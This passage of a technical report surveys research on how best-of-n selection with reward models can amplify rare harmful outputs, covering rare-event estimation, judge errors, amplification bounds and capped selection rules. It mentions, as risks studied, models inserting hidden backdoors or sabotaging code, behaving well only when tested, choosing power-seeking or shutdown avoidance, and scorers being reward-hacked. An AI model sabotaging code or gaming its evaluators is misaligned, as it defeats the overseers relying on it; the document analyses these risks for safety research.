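With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. An error that large can matter as much as the choice between a single draw and best-of-16. Still, this is the strongest evidence that researchers can estimate a p near one in 64 million, the value required in the earlier best-of-64 example.

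*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes small changes to generated text to move it toward unusual outputs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's expected output without sampling, by calculating how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. The method's advantage over sampling grows as events become rarer, but the results are mainly for simple networks with random weights, not trained language models.

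Some methods also work on commercial models without access to their weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used multilevel splitting, with as few as 200 evaluations, to estimate how often artificial prompts make models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Length suits this method because it increases gradually. An agent may delete a company's backups without such gradual signs in its earlier outputs. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

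### What the judges count as harmful

The judge in Angell and colleagues' main experiment is a small language model that rates how useful an answer would be to a malicious user. One answer, which contained a warning that forging passports is illegal followed by "general steps" for doing so, scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. Many of the answers counted as harmful may therefore be no more dangerous than an encyclopedia article. A small judge is also unlikely to assess accurately whether technical instructions would work.

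False alarms matter more when p is small. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer after 10,000 samples, even for a perfectly safe model. The actual judge seems to have a lower false-alarm rate, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are about as common for the other models, they cannot explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they could still account for many of the requests with just one flagged answer.

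Results also depend on the judge. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, 97.6% of requests had a harmful answer after 1,000 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B according to one judge, and 88.0% according to the other.

### From harmful answers to catastrophes

Most of these measurements use openly harmful requests, so they mainly measure how often a model fails to refuse. A catastrophic output might instead be a hidden flaw in code requested for an ordinary purpose. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still insert such flaws, so its refusal rate is not an estimate of p for sabotage.

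Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flatter users or invent facts. They used 20 ordinary but leading questions for each trait, because typical questions would almost never have produced the behaviour. Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under as many as 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

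Importance sampling also becomes harder for agents, because their outputs are long. The likelihood ratio of an output is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the original model's and the proposal's probabilities differ by 1% on every token, always in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. A few outputs can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but they tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

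The proposal, a version of the model that refuses less, will produce more harmful answers to harmful requests, but it may be no more likely to do something catastrophic, such as sabotage code. Importance sampling could then give a very low estimate even if the original model sometimes sabotages code. To build a better proposal, researchers would need examples of the sabotage or a signal that guides the model toward it.

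The definition of a catastrophe also affects p. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, using an input distribution that gives some probability to anything the model might meet in use. They note that the definition would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. For instance, an unlucky choice of tokens can produce a single destructive command but is very unlikely to produce a long, coherent plan to cause damage.

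## Experiments on what selection does to the share of harmful outputs

An operator who has estimated p can calculate the limit np, but the actual share of harmful outputs after best-of-n selection may be far lower. In experiments that compare the share before and after selection, the average amplification factor has ranged from about 0.4 to 1.5, even with 75 or 256 candidates. However, all of these harms were common before selection, so the results are limited evidence about rare ones.

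### Limits based on the scores of safe and unsafe outputs

The most direct evidence comes from Wachi and colleagues, whose pipeline applies a safety filter to the n candidates and returns the highest-scoring one that passes, or nothing if none does. Let p be the probability that a single draw is unsafe but passes the filter. The probability that the pipeline returns an unsafe output is again at most np by the union bound.

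Wachi and colleagues derive closer limits from the upper tails of the scores, meaning the probabilities of very high scores. For a score threshold t, let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is a safe survivor scoring above t, and B(t) the same probability for an unsafe survivor. The pipeline is certain to return an unsafe output if at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe survivor does. The probability of an unsafe output is therefore at least

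(1 − A(t))ⁿ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no safe survivor scores above t, and the second is the probability that no survivor of either kind does. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe gives an upper limit:

1 − (1 − B(t))ⁿ + (1 − A(t) − B(t))ⁿ.

Both limits hold for every t, so an evaluator can pick the threshold that makes each one tightest.

Suppose the probability p that a draw is an unsafe survivor is 1%. For best-of-100, the bound np is then 100%, which is uninformative. If only a tenth of the unsafe survivors score above some threshold, and 10% of all draws are safe survivors that score above it, the chance that best-of-100 selects an unsafe output is at most 9.5%. If every unsafe survivor outscores every safe one, that chance is at least 63%, and it rises to at least 99% for best-of-500. The two cases have the same p and differ only in how the reward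 model ranks the survivors.

### Accurate scorers that still reach the bound

One might hope that a filter and a reward model with small average errors would keep the factor well below n. Wachi and colleagues rule this out with a model that has only two outputs, a safe one and an unsafe one with probability ε. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one higher by a small amount ξ, although neither output is truly better. The pipeline then returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the candidates, with probability

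1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

When nε is small, this nearly reaches the factor-of-n bound. Yet the filter's root-mean-square error is at most √ε, and the reward model's is ξ√ε. If ε is one in a million, √ε is 0.001. The value of ξ can be arbitrarily small because only the order of the scores matters.

In a second artificial example, the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap. Each draw has a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of failing. Safe outputs that pass have a true reward of 0.8, and unsafe ones that pass have a true reward of 0.2. The reward model adds normally distributed noise to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Unsafe outputs therefore score lower on average but sometimes get very high scores.

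In simulations, the unsafe share of returned outputs rose from 0.023 at n = 1 to 0.9996 at n = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. The unsafe share rises slowly at first. With the same settings, it works out at about 3% for n = 16 and 29% for n = 256. This is because safe survivors are 39 times as common as unsafe ones, so in a small batch the best of several safe candidates usually outscores a single unsafe one.

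Wachi and colleagues also ran controls to find the cause of the increase. When they gave safe and unsafe outputs the same noise, the unsafe share fell to zero by n = 32. When they picked a survivor at random instead of the one with the highest score, the unsafe share stayed near its starting value at every n. The increase therefore came from a reward model that sometimes greatly overrated unsafe outputs, not from drawing more candidates by itself.

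### 714 harmful requests with two reward models

To see how real scorers behave, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful test requests from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to determine which of the remaining responses were unsafe. They then selected among the same candidates with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork.

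At n = 1, 9.1% of the returned responses were unsafe. At n = 256, the share was 13.4% with the Beaver reward model, an amplification factor of about 1.5, and 6.8% with the Skywork reward model, a factor of about 0.75. These shares exclude cases in which the filter rejected every candidate.

The factor-of-n bound places no limit on the harmful share here, since 256 times 9.1% is more than 2,000%. At this base rate, the bound exceeds 100% once n reaches 11.

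Wachi and colleagues split the unsafe responses into those returned because no safe candidate passed the filter and those that outscored at least one safe candidate that did. At n = 1, every unsafe response is of the first kind because there is no other candidate. At n = 256, that kind made up 1.6% of returned responses with either reward model. The second kind made up another 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The candidates, filter and labels were identical, so the difference came entirely from the ranking.

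The researchers repeated the Beaver experiment with a different filter, ShieldGemma. The unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a factor of 1.2. Their breakdown of these results also lets us calculate what other scorers would have done. At n = 256, about 39% of the requests that received a response had both safe and unsafe survivors, and about 1% had only unsafe ones. A scorer that always ranked unsafe responses higher would have returned one for about 40% of these requests, 3.3 times the original share. A scorer that always ranked safe responses higher would have returned an unsafe one for about 1%, or 0.08 times the original share. Beaver was far from both extremes, picking the unsafe response in 35% of the cases where both kinds survived.

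These figures depend on the HarmBench classifier. An unsafe survivor is a response that one classifier accepted and another rejected, so some may be harmless. As a further check, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the selected responses for both safety and usefulness. With Beaver, this rating fell as n grew, even though Beaver's own scores rose.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

A reward model can make a behaviour more common on some prompts and rarer on others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

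Shapira and colleagues then ran best-of-n separately on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher on average and on those where it scored correction higher. The share of sycophantic answers rose with n in the first group and fell in the second. They had sorted the prompts using responses from a different base model, so an operator could run a similar check before deployment. However, the check compares average scores, while best-of-n at large n depends on the highest ones. Shapira and colleagues note that rare responses with extreme scores can make the share move the opposite way.

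Experiments with simulated robots also gave mixed results. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Every few steps, the system draws n short sequences of movements, predicts the result of each in a physics simulator, and carries out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. With no selection, the robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of attempts, across 60 task settings with ten attempts each. With n = 75, it did so in 4.5% of attempts when the simulator was accurate, and in 9.1% on average when the researchers had added errors to the simulator.

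| Experiment | n | Harmful share without selection | With selection | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues, Llama Guard and Beaver | 256 | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.5 |
| Wachi and colleagues, Llama Guard and Skywork | 256 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 0.75 |
| Wachi and colleagues, ShieldGemma and Beaver | 256 | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Khattar and colleagues, accurate simulator | 75 | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0.44 |
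| Khattar and colleagues, faulty simulators | 75 | 10.3% | 9.1% | 0.88 |

The robot figures are not directly comparable with the rest because the system selects up to 40 times in one attempt, so 75 does not cap the factor for the whole attempt.

Khattar and colleagues found that although faulty simulators made violations slightly rarer overall, unsafe movements that the simulator had predicted to be safe became more common as n grew. No rule that relies on the same predictions can remove these errors. In one analysis, the researchers discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and selected the best of the rest. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75, so 15 times as many candidates led to 1.7 times as many of these errors.

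On one task, which involved placing a banana, the share of attempts with a violation rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50. The researchers picked this task after seeing the results, so part of the increase may be chance.

### Penalised selection with a limit that does not depend on n

Wachi and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the filter but doesn't always return the top-scoring survivor. They call it constrained pessimistic sampling. It first clips the scores to a fixed range of width R, then picks a survivor at random, giving one with score r a weight of

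max(0, (r − λ)/β).

The operator sets β, and a larger value makes the weights more equal. The method then sets λ so that the average weight of the survivors is 1. A survivor with weight 2 is twice as likely to be returned as under a uniform random choice.

Let κ be the share of unsafe outputs among everything that passes the filter. Wachi and colleagues prove that, however large n is, the method returns an unsafe output with probability at most

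κ + √[(R/β) × κ(1 − κ)].

Their proof also contains a simpler limit on the probability, (1 + R/β)κ, because no weight can exceed 1 + R/β. In the artificial example with noisy scores, R = 4, β = 1 and κ = 2.5%, so the published formula gives 34% and the simpler limit gives 12.5%. In the simulations, the unsafe share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n.

The two limits differ much more for rare harms. If κ is one in a billion, the published formula allows a probability of about 63 in a million, but the limit on the weights allows only 5 in a billion. The published formula is weaker because it uses only the chi-squared divergence.

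The protection also depends on β, since the method becomes more like plain best-of-n as β shrinks. At n = 8,192, the unsafe share in the simulations was 1.5% with β = 1, 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15% with β = 0.02.

Penalised selection can be less safe than plain selection. With Skywork and n = 256, it returned an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Skywork tended to rank safe responses highest, so following its scores more closely reduced harm. Penalised selection stays closer to the filtered distribution and so keeps more of its unsafe responses. An operator who trusts the scorer but still uses the penalty therefore gives up some safety to guard against the scorer being wrong.

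### True quality that rises and then falls

Most experiments on best-of-n measure average quality instead of harm. They usually follow the design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). One reward model, the gold model, stands in for human judgement. Researchers train a second, the proxy, on the gold model's preferences, use the proxy to select outputs, and then score the selected outputs with the gold model.

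In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used this design with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. They trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of responses, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In several runs, the average gold score rose and then fell as n increased, while the proxy score kept rising.

Their analysis shows that a small increase in n makes an output more likely if its rank is above e^(−1/n) and less likely if its rank is below. This threshold is about 0.94 at n = 16 and 0.99 at n = 100. More draws improve true quality only while the outputs that gain probability are better, on a weighted average, than those that lose it. A proxy that is right about nearly all outputs can still fail this condition at large n.

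To test this, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that matched the true reward exactly except among the highest-scoring outputs, where a higher score meant lower quality. They compared best-of-n with a softer rule that picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their scores. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50. The factor-of-n bound also applies to this rule, because it returns one of the n draws.

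Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it needs a further condition, such as quality having at most one peak or trough as rank increases. Without such a condition, an operator who sees harm rise and then fall cannot assume that increasing n further is safe.

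A counterexample is a rare harmful class with 99% of its probability near rank 0.9 and the other 1% near rank 0.9999. By the formula n × uⁿ⁻¹, the class has these amplification factors:

| n | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 37 |

As n grows, the factor rises, falls, rises again and then falls toward zero. Someone who tested only n = 60 could conclude that selection reduces this harm, even though a much larger n would make it 37 times as likely.

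Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the turn comes when scores follow normal distributions. Suppose correct answers have the higher mean score and wrong answers the larger standard deviation. Wrong answers then begin to win at around

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

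If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, this puts the turning point at about 23 draws. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it is at about 270,000. A small change in the scorer can therefore move the turning point from a practical number of draws to one that no operator would use. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, so the conditions for a turn are common.

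The formula leaves out how common wrong answers are, which matters little when both kinds of answer are common but a great deal when harms are rare. In the artificial example of Wachi and colleagues, the formula gives a turning point of about 1.3 draws. Yano and colleagues also give a version that uses the expected number of each kind of output. That version gives a turning point of about 200 draws, because only 1% of draws are unsafe survivors.

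Training the scorer on more data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxy scorers on 600 to 300,000 preferences and tried values of n up to 8,192. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preferences.

A rare catastrophe can't be seen in any of these quality curves. If quality lies between 0 and 1, a catastrophe with a probability of 64 in a billion lowers the average by at most 64 in a billion. Average quality could therefore still be rising at an n that makes the catastrophe 64 times as likely.

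### Light and heavy score tails

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right selection rule depends on how many outputs score near the maximum. They scale scores between 0 and 1 and model the probability of scoring within d of the maximum as d^(1/k). About 32% of outputs score above 0.9 when k = 2, which they call a heavy tail, compared with 1% when k = 0.5, a light tail.

In their analysis, rules that put most of the probability on the top candidates, as best-of-n does, work better when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the few outstanding candidates. Cautious rules work better when high scores are plentiful, because selecting only the highest scores increases exposure to the scorer's errors. Their method estimates k for each prompt from its highest scores and adjusts the selection rule to match. They tested it on mathematics, multiple-choice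 questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, true quality under best-of-n typically peaked and then declined, while a fixed cautious rule stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher peaks than the cautious rule and largely avoided the decline.

This kind of heavy tail differs from the one in Wachi and colleagues' analysis, which compares unsafe outputs with safe ones. Hsu and colleagues look at all the scores together, so their measure can't show whether harmful or harmless outputs fill the top ranks. The heaviness of the tail also has no direct effect on plain best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. The measure is useful for choosing a selection rule that depends on the size of the scores, but Hsu and colleagues don't use it to estimate an amplification factor.

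### From harms near 10% to harms near one in a billion

An experiment with a base probability near 10% cannot produce a factor much above 10, whatever the scorer does, so the observed factors of 0.4 to 1.5 do not establish that real scorers always stay far below the factor-of-n bound. If 9.1% of outputs are harmful, some of them must rank at or below about 0.91, where best-of-256 almost never selects anything. A class with a probability of one in a billion can lie entirely in the top billionth of ranks, where best-of-256 amplifies it by a factor of almost 256.

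Rare harms are also nearly absent from these experiments. Wachi and colleagues generated 228,608 responses in total, including those they used to set up the methods. A harm that occurs once in a billion responses would have had about a 0.02% chance of appearing among them. In the ShieldGemma experiment, no unsafe candidate survived among the 256 generated for about 60% of requests, so selection had no harmful output to amplify for most requests.

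The effect of selection may also depend on the kind of harm. Developers train safety filters and reward models on examples of common harms, such as instructions for a crime, so a scorer may have learned to rank these low. The same scorer may give a high score to a program that passes every test but contains a hidden backdoor. The factors measured on openly harmful requests, 0.75 for Skywork and 1.5 for Beaver, are therefore weak evidence of whether either scorer would make backdoors rarer or more common.

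Evaluators can learn more about rare harms by measuring ranks than by waiting for harmful outputs to appear. They could take a known harmful output, score it alongside 10,000 ordinary outputs for the same prompt, and count how many score higher. If 50 do, its rank is about 0.995, which gives an amplification factor of about 15 for best-of-16 and 71 for best-of-256. This method doesn't require an estimate of p, but the example must resemble what the model would produce. A backdoor that an engineer writes for the test may score lower than one the model would write, which would make the calculated factor too low.

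## How the protection weakens at very large n

The factor-of-n bound limits the probability of a harmful output to np, so it loosens with every extra draw. When n reaches 1/p, the limit is 100% and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Beyond that point, protection depends entirely on the scorer ranking harmful outputs below harmless ones.

### The threshold at n = 1/p

With n = 1/p independent draws, the chance that at least one candidate is harmful is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%, for large n. The chance is 9.5% with a tenth as many draws, 95% with three times as many and 99.995% with ten times as many. The guarantee against a given harm therefore weakens until it is gone over about two orders of magnitude of n, and this happens at smaller n for more common harms. Best-of-10,000 has no guarantee against a harm that occurs once in 10,000 draws, but it still returns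 a one-in-a-billion harm at most once in 100,000 uses.

A harmful candidate also has to win. Let a be the probability that a single draw is harmless and outranks every harmful output, and suppose that the harmful outputs are next to one another in the ranking. By the exact distribution, vⁿ − uⁿ, best-of-n then returns a harmful output with probability

(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − p)ⁿ.

The table gives this probability for a harm with p = one in a million.

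| How often a draw outranks the harmful outputs | n = 100,000 | n = 1 million | n = 10 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | 100% |
| Once in 10 million draws | 9.4% | 57% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in a million draws | 8.6% | 23% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| Once in 100,000 draws | 3.5% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At 100,000 draws, the first three scorers are about equally dangerous. At 100 million, the first scorer returns a harmful output every time and the other three almost never do. The difference between the first two depends on outputs that occur once in 10 million draws. A developer who checked the scorer on a million ordinary outputs would probably not have seen one.

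As n grows without limit, best-of-n returns the highest-scoring output the base model can produce. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that finding this output reliably takes more than 1/π(y) draws, where π(y) is its base probability. That many draws is impractical for one specific long text. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of one half each has a base probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. But a harmful class may contain an enormous number of texts, such as every program that uses a certain trick to fool the scorer, and their total probability can be high enough for a practical number of draws to find one.

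### Sample counts in use

Operators have a reason to increase n. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems by repeated sampling, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation.

The largest documented sample counts come from programming contests. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) lists the earlier systems. AlphaCode generated around 100,000 programs per problem in 2022, and AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million in 2023. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics, used up to 10,000, and its successor o3 reached a similar result with about 1,000. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed few details of their 2025 contest systems.

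Samadi and colleagues' system, GenCluster, used the open model gpt-oss-120b to generate 5,000 programs for each part of a problem. It grouped programs that behaved alike, held a tournament in which the model compared pairs of programs, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. Its score on the 2025 Olympiad, out of a maximum of 600, rose from 332 with 50 programs per part to 447 with 5,000, enough for a gold medal. Ranking mattered a great deal, since random programs from the same pool of 5,000 scored only 300. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that extra computation helps only to the extent that a system ranks its candidates accurately.

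These systems are more complicated than best-of-n, but the union bound still applies. Every submitted program comes from the pool, so the chance that any submitted program is harmful is at most the size of the pool times p. An Olympiad problem has up to 12 parts, so GenCluster's pool for one problem may contain 60,000 programs.

Agents take longer to run, and the documented values of n are lower for them. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 12 long tasks, ranging from writing code for graphics processors to developing software exploits, with a budget of 100 agents for each. Running more independent agents and keeping the best result soon stopped helping, and ten teams of ten agents did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. Using teams lowers n from 100 to 10, but each draw is now a whole team's work. Selection can therefore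 multiply a team's base probability of harm by at most 10, though that probability may differ greatly from a single agent's.

Using smaller models can also increase n. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, expect developers to sample models hundreds or thousands of times for frontier research problems. They calculate that, for a fixed compute budget, it is often best to train a smaller model on more data and sample it more often. By their formula, one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 70 samples from a one-billion-parameter model. An operator who switches to the smaller model and uses the same compute for sampling raises the cap on amplification from 1 to 70.

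### Score gains against the cap

The table lists the benefit of selection and the limit np for each of these sample counts. The benefit is the best candidate's expected score, in standard deviations above the base model's mean, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

| n | Example | Expected best score | Limit for p = 10⁻⁴ | Limit for p = 10⁻⁶ | Limit for p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
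| 10 | Ten agent teams | 1.54 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 100 single agents | 2.51 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | o3 | 3.24 | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 5,000 | GenCluster, one part | 3.68 | 50% | 0.5% | 5 in a million |
| 10,000 | o1-ioi | 3.85 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | AlphaCode | 4.39 | vacuous | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | AlphaCode 2 | 4.86 | vacuous | 100% | 0.1% |

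Going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the expected score by half and the cap on the probability of harm by a factor of 1,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a billion and is as bad as losing a million standard deviations of score. In the worst case, the expected loss from n draws is n/1,000 standard deviations. Subtracting this from the expected score gives a guaranteed value of 1.53 at n = 10, 2.41 at n = 100, 2.24 at n = 1,000 and −6.15 at n = 10,000. The guaranteed value peaks at around 300 draws, even though the cap on the catastrophe's probability is still only 0.1% at a million draws.

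Hard problems add a further risk, because correct answers to them are rare. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an incomplete test suite can let through false positives as n grows. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in 100,000 draws, and a flawed program that passes the tests once in 10,000 draws. If the operator picks at random among the programs that pass, best-of-100 returns a flawed one about 1% of the time. Usually nothing passes, so the operator knows the attempt has failed. Best-of-100,000 almost always finds a program that passes, and 91% of the time it returns a flawed one.

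### Why a scorer's errors matter more as n grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far the true quality of best-of-n can fall short of a better model's. They assume that the learned scorer has a small mean squared error, ε², on outputs drawn from the base model. They also use coverage, C, to measure how easily base-model samples can stand in for the better model's outputs. C is the average, over the better model's outputs, of how many times more likely each output is under that model than under the base model, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. If the better model picks evenly among correct answers, and the base model is right 5% of the time, C is 20.

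For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

C × ln(1/ε)/n + √(n × ε²).

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term, derived using the factor-of-n bound, grows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on returned outputs is at most ε times the square root of their average amplification factor. That factor is at most n, so the error is at most ε√n. With a root-mean-square error ε of 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1 at n = 10,000, where it no longer provides a guarantee. This threshold, n = 1/ε², matches the threshold for rare harm, n = 1/p. An output of probability p that the scorer overrates by 1 adds p to the mean squared error, so ε² equals p if the scorer makes no other errors.

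Huang and colleagues show that a better proof could not remove the second term. For any n, they construct a model with an ordinary output, a good output, and a bad output that has probability 1/(2n). The scorer ranks the bad output highest and overrates it by the smaller of √(n × ε²) and 1. Because the bad output is rare, this adds at most ε²/2 to the mean squared error. Yet it appears among the n candidates at least 39% of the time, and best-of-n returns it whenever it appears. With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the bad output has a probability of one in 2,000 and the scorer overrates it by 0.32.

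In a second construction, an overrated output has a probability of at least 3/n, so it appears in more than 95% of batches. By the rule of three, a developer who has examined N outputs has probably seen any given kind of output that is more common than 3/N. If n is larger than N, best-of-n regularly returns kinds of output that the developer's tests were too small to find.

Both constructions show that a small average error cannot rule out a large loss at any given n. They do not prove that a particular scorer's choices keep getting worse as n grows, because the rare output changes with n. Huang and colleagues add that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

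### The pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues' remedy uses the same weights as Wachi and colleagues' penalised selection but has no safety filter. A larger β keeps the weights more equal. The remedy goes through a batch of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh draw from the base model.

The limit on those weights caps amplification at a factor of 1 + R/β for the ideal version of the method, whatever n is, where R is the width of the range of scores. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11. A KL-divergence penalty, which has exponential weights, allows a factor of up to e^(R/β), or about 22,000 for the same settings.

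Huang and colleagues tested both approaches with several models and reward models, using up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows how Mistral-7B's accuracy changed relative to single draws on two sets of mathematics problems. OASST is the smallest of their reward models and ArmoRM the largest.

| Problems | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
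| GSM8K (school level) | ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MATH (harder) | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| MATH (harder) | ArmoRM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The pessimistic rule prevented the losses from the weak scorer but also lost part of the gain from the strong one. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. When they also tuned n, best-of-n did about as well as the pessimistic rule. Their theory predicts this for problems whose answers are either right or wrong.

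### The 2026 reassessment

Sriraman and Block argue that the way that analysis measures quality makes best-of-n look suboptimal. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the numerical size of a reward may mean little. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the goal is win rate.

Their limit on the shortfall again has two parts. One is roughly nε, where ε is now the share of pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly. The other is the part of the better model's probability that would need amplification by more than about n. Suppose the better model gives half its probability to answers that it produces 1,000 times as often as the base model. With a cap of 100, selection can supply only a tenth of that half, which leaves a gap of 45 percentage points that closes if the cap rises to 1,000.

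The two analyses are compatible. Huang and colleagues' examples depend on rare outputs whose true quality is far from their score, and such outputs hardly affect a win rate. The reassessment is therefore little reassurance about catastrophes. In a win rate, an answer that destroys a company's data counts as one lost comparison, just like a slightly clumsy answer. If p is one in a million, best-of-10,000 may return the destructive answer 1% of the time, which lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point. With an otherwise accurate scorer, going from 16 draws to 10,000 raises the win rate by almost six points, so an operator who tuned n for win rate alone would accept the added risk.

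Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n exploits the scorer's errors when n is too large. They propose drawing n outputs and returning one at random from the top n/M by score, for a fixed M, which is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M. A draw in the top group is returned with probability M/n, so each of the n draws is both harmful and returned with probability at most p × M/n. Summing over all n draws, the probability of returning a harmful output is at most Mp, however large n is. The operator does not need to estimate a score threshold, which was the weakness of building a quantilizer by redrawing. With n = 10,000 and M = 16, the operator picks from the top 625 outputs, and a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per draw is returned with probability at most 16 in a million.

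### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses the softer rule that Khalaf and colleagues tested. It returns a candidate with score r with probability proportional to e^(r/λ). Here λ is a temperature: near zero the rule becomes plain best-of-n, and at very high values it becomes a random choice. The paper derives the exact probability of returning an output y:

π(y) × E[n × e^(r(y)/λ) / (e^(r(y)/λ) + S)],

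where S is the sum of e^(r/λ) over the other n − 1 draws, and E is the average over those draws. The average is the amplification factor of y, and two limits on it follow:

- S is never negative, so the fraction is at most n.
- If all scores lie between 0 and 1, each of the n terms in the denominator is at least 1, so the denominator is at least n. The numerator is at most n × e^(1/λ), so the fraction is at most e^(1/λ).

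The amplification factor is therefore at most the smaller of n and e^(1/λ). At λ = 0.25, e^(1/λ) is about 55, so even a million draws can amplify a harm by a factor of at most about 55. This limit is very sensitive to the temperature λ, and at λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000. An operator can set the limit to 16 by setting λ to 1/ln 16, or about 0.36.

The second limit also depends on the range of the scores. If scores run from 0 to 10, the limit is e^(10/λ), and if scores are unbounded above, only the cap of n remains. Many reward models produce unbounded scores, so an operator would have to clip or rescale them first. Plain best-of-n and Sriraman and Block's rule use only the order of the scores, so they don't have this problem.

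### What a fixed cap costs

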